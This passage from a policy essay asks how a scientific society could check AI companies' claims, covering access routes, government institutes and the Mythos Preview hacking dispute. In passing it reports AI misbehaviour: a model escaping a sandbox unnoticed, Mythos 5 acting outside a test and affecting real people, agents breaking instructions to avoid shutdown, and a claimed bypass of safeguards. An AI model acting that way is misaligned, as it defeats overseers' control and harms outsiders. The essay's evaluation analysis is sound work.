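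In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005), Biham, Biryukov and Shamir described their best attack on a shortened version of the Skipjack cipher, which reached 31 of the 32 rounds. It needed about 2⁷⁸ steps, compared with 2⁸⁰ for trying every key, and it did not work on the full cipher. In 2002, another researcher claimed to have broken all 32 rounds, but in 2009 he and his co-authors wrote that no such attack was known.

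So the five reviewers were right about shortcuts, as far as anyone knows. But their report gave the public no idea that a published attack would work on the cipher if one round, or three small operations, were removed. Only open study showed that this safety margin was narrower than cryptographers usually prefer.

Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival product, had complained that the reviewers would see only part of the system. The reviewers agreed that the rest mattered, including the data field that would let police identify the right key, but left it for a later report. The following year, Matt Blaze tested a prototype and found the scheme's embarrassing flaw, a way to get around that field.

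An AI company could offer a panel similar access, with a few weeks on its premises, company staff to run the tests, and freedom to publish a verdict without the details. The panel might well get the right answer. But by 1993 the NSA had spent years trying to break Skipjack, its own design, using well-developed methods, and AI testing has no methods as mature. Outsiders could also check the Skipjack verdict five years later, whereas a company may never release its model.

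### Routes to access today

Most outsiders who test unreleased models do so with the company's agreement. AISI tests leading systems before and after release and works with the companies to strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A society could sign a similar agreement, but a company could decline or offer only a few days of access.

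The terms of access vary from one agreement to the next. METR said in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, and that METR's other published reports had not needed such approval. In December 2026 AISI reported that a model codenamed DERWENT escaped a sandbox unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts, but did not name the model's owner.

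Legal protection for testers would help a panel that uses the public product, though it would not give the panel anything the company doesn't already sell. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" under which companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. More than 350 people signed a letter in support. That October, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for such research. It reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control of their own services, which suggests that the promise not to ban testers is more useful than the promise not to sue them.

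The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their plans for managing severe risks, while California's SB-53 makes large developers publish theirs. They scored 12 companies' plans against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the plans largely lacked independent oversight.

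The Code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of a model, its full reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as no riskier than one already known to be safe are exempt. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They can normally delay publication for no more than 30 working days, or about six weeks. That is much shorter than the seven months officials spent on the laser study in 1986–87, but still more than half the time between Anthropic's recent releases. A society's panel could apply for access, but the company decides who qualifies and how many evaluators are enough. Meta refused to sign the Code.

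Requests under the AI Act are harder for developers to refuse. The Act sets up a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, whom the Commission chooses as individuals. They can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model and ask the Commission to demand information from its developer. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and can require access to the model and its source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

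A society could not join the scientific panel, but its members could if they were independent of every AI provider, which would exclude many of the people a society might want to send. The experts would also be working for the Commission and could not publish confidential material on the society's behalf. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so these powers may not reach the unreleased models that cause the most worry.

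In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework works as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims creating one. The access is for the government, so a scientific society's experts could use it only if an agency invited them. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what an invited expert would be free to say.

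| Route | Open to a society? | Secrecy | Who can hold up publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | If the company agrees | Negotiated | Sometimes the company, with no fixed limit |
| Safe harbour for testers | Yes, where a company adopts one | Rules for reporting flaws | The company, while it fixes a flaw |
| EU Code of Practice | By application to the company | Limits on sensitive findings | The company, normally for up to 30 working days |
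| EU scientific panel or appointed experts | Mainly to members as individuals | The Act's confidentiality rules | The experts report to EU officials |
| US framework of June 2026 | No | Unpublished | Unpublished |

### Why a company might say no

Security is the most serious reason. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could run it without safeguards, and each additional person or site with access makes theft more likely. But a panel rarely needs its own copy. It could work on the company's premises, as the Skipjack reviewers worked at government sites, or send its tests to a model on the company's servers.

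The tests can also do damage. When AISI tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, it had deliberately turned on internet access, and Anthropic's usual protections against hacking were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Although AISI had been building its testing team since 2023, it had to pause its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how the institute designs its tests, with help from Britain's national cybersecurity centre. A scientific society has no laboratory of this kind and would need to borrow one. But keeping outsiders away would not have prevented the four earlier incidents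 that Anthropic disclosed, which happened during its own evaluations, in environments that a partner had built.

Companies also have trade secrets. In 2024 OpenAI included "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding its models' full reasoning from customers, since a rival could use that text to train its own model. This is a fair objection to a panel that includes a competitor's employee, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attempts behind a published result or the date testing stopped.

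Misuse is another worry. A version of the model without refusals, or a report that printed the prompts that worked, could help somebody build a weapon. The panel could give those details to the company and publish only the finding, but readers would have to trust the panel, as they had to trust the Skipjack reviewers until 1998.

A company might also refuse because it expects an embarrassing answer. It is unlikely to admit this, so outsiders may be unable to tell a prudent refusal from a self-serving one. A panel could at least publish a list of what it asked for, what it received and the company's stated reasons for withholding the rest. It should also decline to endorse any claim that depends on the missing evidence.

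## What could a society add to government institutes, auditors and international panels?

Governments, non-profits and the United Nations already judge AI companies' claims. Some of them can test models that a scientific society might never see.

| Body | Sponsor | Access | Method | Freedom to publish | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | Unreleased models, by agreement | Its own tests | Publishes many results, sometimes without naming the model | Days to weeks |
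| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | American government | Unreleased models, by agreement | Its own tests | The government decides | Weeks |
| METR | Donors | Varies by company | Its own tests, and reviews of companies' reports | Usually free, but OpenAI once had to approve the text | Days to weeks |
| Epoch AI | Grants and paid projects | Mostly public models and data | Benchmarks and reviews of evidence | Free, unless a contract limits it | About two months for Mythos Preview |
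| Auditors under the White House accord | The companies they audit | Set by contract | Audits of the company | Set by contract | Companies must hire them by 31 December 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | British government, with about 30 countries | Published research | Literature review | The chair has the final say | Yearly, with short updates |
| UN scientific panel | United Nations | Published research | Literature review | The panel has the final say | Yearly, with short briefs |

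The two government institutes have the best access. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But its future role is unclear, because the president's order of June 2026 put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency in charge of early access to frontier models and gave NIST only a consultative role. Both institutes also answer to governments that want AI companies to prosper. In 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones, which may well be right but was also welcome news for the department that runs CAISI.

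The non-profits also have ties to AI companies. METR doesn't charge the companies whose models it tests, but it depends on them for access. Epoch AI, a research institute, built a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Its contract kept it from disclosing the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test.

Auditors are the newest of these groups. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist. An audit of internal controls would show whether a company follows its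 own procedures, not what its model can do.

### Forty scientists and a recorded vote

Britain launched the International AI Safety Report in November 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bengio had full editorial control over the first version, and that the writers used only published sources and had no way to include secret or company data. Government representatives could comment and record their dissent. Ireland's representative complained that the tone was "excessively negative".

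A yearly report can't keep up with individual models. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition treated hacking by AI as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition described real incidents. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The UN General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025, after an argument about who would control it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Secretary-General Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and he recommended 40 of them to the Assembly. The members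 serve in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States, and a few, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, work for technology companies.

On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the appointments to its 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine objected to the Russian expert's links with a state-owned bank, and that China wanted the panel to focus on helping countries build their own AI capacity. The American delegate said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact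 of artificial intelligence*. That was an odd objection to the panel, which may not recommend policy, but the delegate was also objecting to the UN's new forum for governments on AI.

Britain voted in favour but urged the panel's members to agree and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Five months later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the panel had still not made clear how it secured its independence or how anyone could tell.

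The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first, was finished in less than five months and covers seven areas, from AI science to children's safety. The panel wrote that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because clear evidence about a risk may arrive too late to act on. It called the institutions that could independently assess AI's capabilities and risks "embryonic", and noted that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

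The panel reported that AI agents had already broken their instructions, including in laboratory tests where they did so to avoid being shut down. News coverage concentrated instead on its finding that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions. That is true but less useful, since nobody can guarantee this about any complex software, or about people.

Governments discussed the report in Geneva that July. Tanner and colleagues write that the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline, while a White House adviser talked about adoption and economic growth. The panel had made no recommendations, so governments could welcome its report without committing to anything. But its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, said in the United Nations (2026) launch announcement that the forces driving AI "are not the forces that will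 deliver its benefits". This political judgement appeared alongside the scientific findings, and the APS Council was criticised for something similar in 1987.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public, because the model was too good at hacking. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to secure their software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits.

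An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at both than its earlier models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the company's evidence. Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, some flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and it wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

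Carlini and colleagues said they had found thousands of serious flaws, but over 99 percent had not been fixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. They admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". For some of the flaws, they published the hash of a document, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal its contents. Once Anthropic releases the document, readers can compute its hash and, if it matches the published one, confirm that the company had the same text in April. Readers can't tell from the hash how many worthless reports the company also had.

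Contractors also reviewed 198 of the flaw reports and gave 89 percent of them exactly the same severity rating as the model had. For a random sample, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.04

so the true rate of agreement would probably lie between about 85 and 93 percent. But Anthropic sent its contractors the flaws it considered most severe, so the sample wasn't random. The company's estimate of more than a thousand further critical flaws assumes that the rest are similar.

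AISI published its own tests of an early version of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could do a year earlier. It was also the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. However, the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

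In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, had completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better. If both really succeeded 45 percent of the time, about a quarter of such comparisons would still show a gap of three or more successes. AISI's smaller puzzles no longer helped either, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time.

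### The sceptics' case

Some critics objected that they could not test the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted one who thought it "smells overhyped" and wanted to know how much humans had helped.

The sceptics' most popular experiment comes from Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort gave eight small, cheap models the piece of code that contained one of Anthropic's showcase flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted the flaw, and one also fully worked out the much subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing service for finding flaws.

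Fort acknowledged that he had not tested whether small models could find the flaws in a whole operating system by themselves. After a reader challenged him, he gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one recognised in all three runs that the code was now safe, while the others raised false alarms.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a LessWrong essay by a former penetration tester, reports that Fort's prompt for the OpenBSD test hinted at the type of error. Another security company, Semgrep, gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models the right files without such hints, and none of them found either flaw. The essay also found that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who had called Mythos "marketing hype" and cited Fort's research, was an adviser to AISLE.

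The sceptics had stronger evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Stenberg, had expected a long list of problems from Mythos Preview, but *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reported only one real flaw, of low severity. Other AI tools had already searched the program thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find. But a later curl release fixed 18 more flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, and Fort says that AISLE found six flaws in the code after Mythos had scanned it. Firefox provides evidence against the sceptics, since its developers fixed 423 security flaws in April and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them.

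In June Epoch AI published Ho's review of the public evidence. Ho combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Part of the disagreement arose because some people had compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker early version of Mythos. Most of the benchmarks test exploiting flaws rather than finding them, and some of the scores came from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves.

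Ho counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had recorded. The total was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of extra searching at the time, so Ho could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model. If the organisations had spent three or four times as much on searches with an older model, they might have found just as many.

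### What a panel could have settled

By June the evidence on exploits was fairly convincing. Nobody had shown how much better Mythos was at finding flaws for the same money, and a panel could have tested that directly. It could pick 20 programs at random, give Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the same budget and tools for each, and ask the maintainers to judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. It would need that many programs because curl and Firefox gave such different results. At the price of Anthropic's OpenBSD search, the runs would cost

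20 programs × 3 models × $20,000 = $1.2 million

That is about 1 percent of what Anthropic set aside for Glasswing, but 48 times the $25,000 the APS budgeted for a short report in 2013.

Checking the unpublished flaws would cost much less. A few experts who had signed confidentiality agreements could draw a random sample of the reports and check how many described real flaws. Anthropic promised to release the documents whose hashes it had published within 135 days of reporting each flaw. For flaws reported by 7 April, that deadline had passed by 20 August, so a panel could check whether the company kept its promise.

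A society would have been less help in finding out whether Mythos could defeat a well-defended network. That requires tests on a realistic network guarded by people or software, and AISI is already building such tests.

No panel could have settled whether Anthropic was right to restrict the model. In the formula for expected harm, the restriction mainly reduced N, the number of people who could try to misuse the model, but it also kept the model from many people who wanted to protect their own software. Weighing those effects depends partly on values and partly on a guess about how soon a rival would release something similar.

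A panel would also have had to work quickly. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters. Ho's review came out two days later, too late to influence the release.

The next dispute moved even faster. Three days after Fable 5's release, the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both down worldwide. Abdulla (2026) reports in *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* that somebody had claimed users could get around Fable's safeguards and have it help find software flaws. Anthropic disputed this. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after the company added safeguards. A small group of experts with access to the model could probably have checked within days whether the method worked and whether it gave users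 anything that other models didn't.

### Why earlier proposals chose other hosts

When Pouget and colleagues considered in 2024 who should run a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, they assessed three possible hosts.

| Host | Competent | Independent | Able to withstand political disputes | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
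| OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, is the closest of these to a scientific society. Pouget and colleagues rated it highest for independence. But it often raises money one project at a time, which could make its work unreliable or give funders influence over it. They also doubted that it would have as much leverage with AI companies as a body with closer ties to governments. They thought all three hosts were plausible and did not recommend one over the others.

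Pouget and colleagues advised against relying on the UN alone. They wanted governments to help write a broad UN report, as they do for the UN's climate panel, where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line. This takes years but makes it harder for those governments to reject the findings. A separate group of independent scientists would report on advanced AI every year. They warned that a UN panel run purely by scientists might have the weaknesses of both approaches, with less depth on AI risks and little political support.

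The UN set up a panel of scientists anyway. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which experts would write the yearly report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. It also proposed working groups that would publish twice a year, and more often if something urgent came up. The United States voted against the panel, which fits the warning about political support, but it objected to the UN's involvement in AI altogether and might have opposed any version.

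These proposals were for regular surveys of a whole field, which need support from many countries. Global membership matters much less when a panel checks one company's claim about one model, but the objections about money and bargaining power still apply.

### A society's strengths and weaknesses

In the Mythos dispute, many of the people with strong opinions had something to sell. Anthropic was selling the model, and AISLE and Semgrep sell security tools. Schneier's tie to AISLE became known only because an essayist happened to see it on LinkedIn. A society that required its panel members to declare their interests would have had an advantage here. Tanner and colleagues describe a July 2026 discussion in which participants generally agreed that AI needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes.

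A society also can't fine a company or ban its products. Companies might therefore speak more openly to a society than to CAISI, whose parent department ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. But they can ignore a society more easily.

A scientific society's standing comes from its members and its record. If ACM got a claim about software security badly wrong, many of the people best able to notice would be its own members. The APS took three years to correct its 2022 missile-defence study, but anyone can now compare the two editions. A government institute can lose its purpose after an election changes the government, as CAISI's predecessor did.

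Societies can also recruit from universities, companies and laboratories for a single study, whereas AISI has to hire people or pay contractors. A computing society like ACM would still need a partner to check a claim about biological viruses.

The practical problems are more serious. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while a society would probably have a dozen volunteers and one or two employees. Volunteers can read evidence in the evenings, but they can't easily run thousands of tests. A society could pay AISI or METR to run the tests, but it would then depend on a body whose work it might also need to judge.

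Members' politics could also make people distrust a society's findings. AI researchers disagree about whether companies should slow down, and many have signed public letters about it. The international panels have the same problem, since Bengio, who leads one and co-chairs the other, signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. His views don't make the reports wrong, but they give people who disagree with him an easy reason to dismiss the findings. A society could appoint people from both sides, though ACM's encryption panel did that in 1994 and reached no conclusion about the disputed chip.

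Comparing what the other bodies publish would take a society the least effort. Ho did this for Mythos in about two months without special access. A society could also ask Anthropic, AISI and critics such as Fort to answer one another's points in public, much as Barry Casper suggested to the APS in 1974. If the accord's auditors publish their reports, somebody will need to read those critically too, because the companies will have paid for them.
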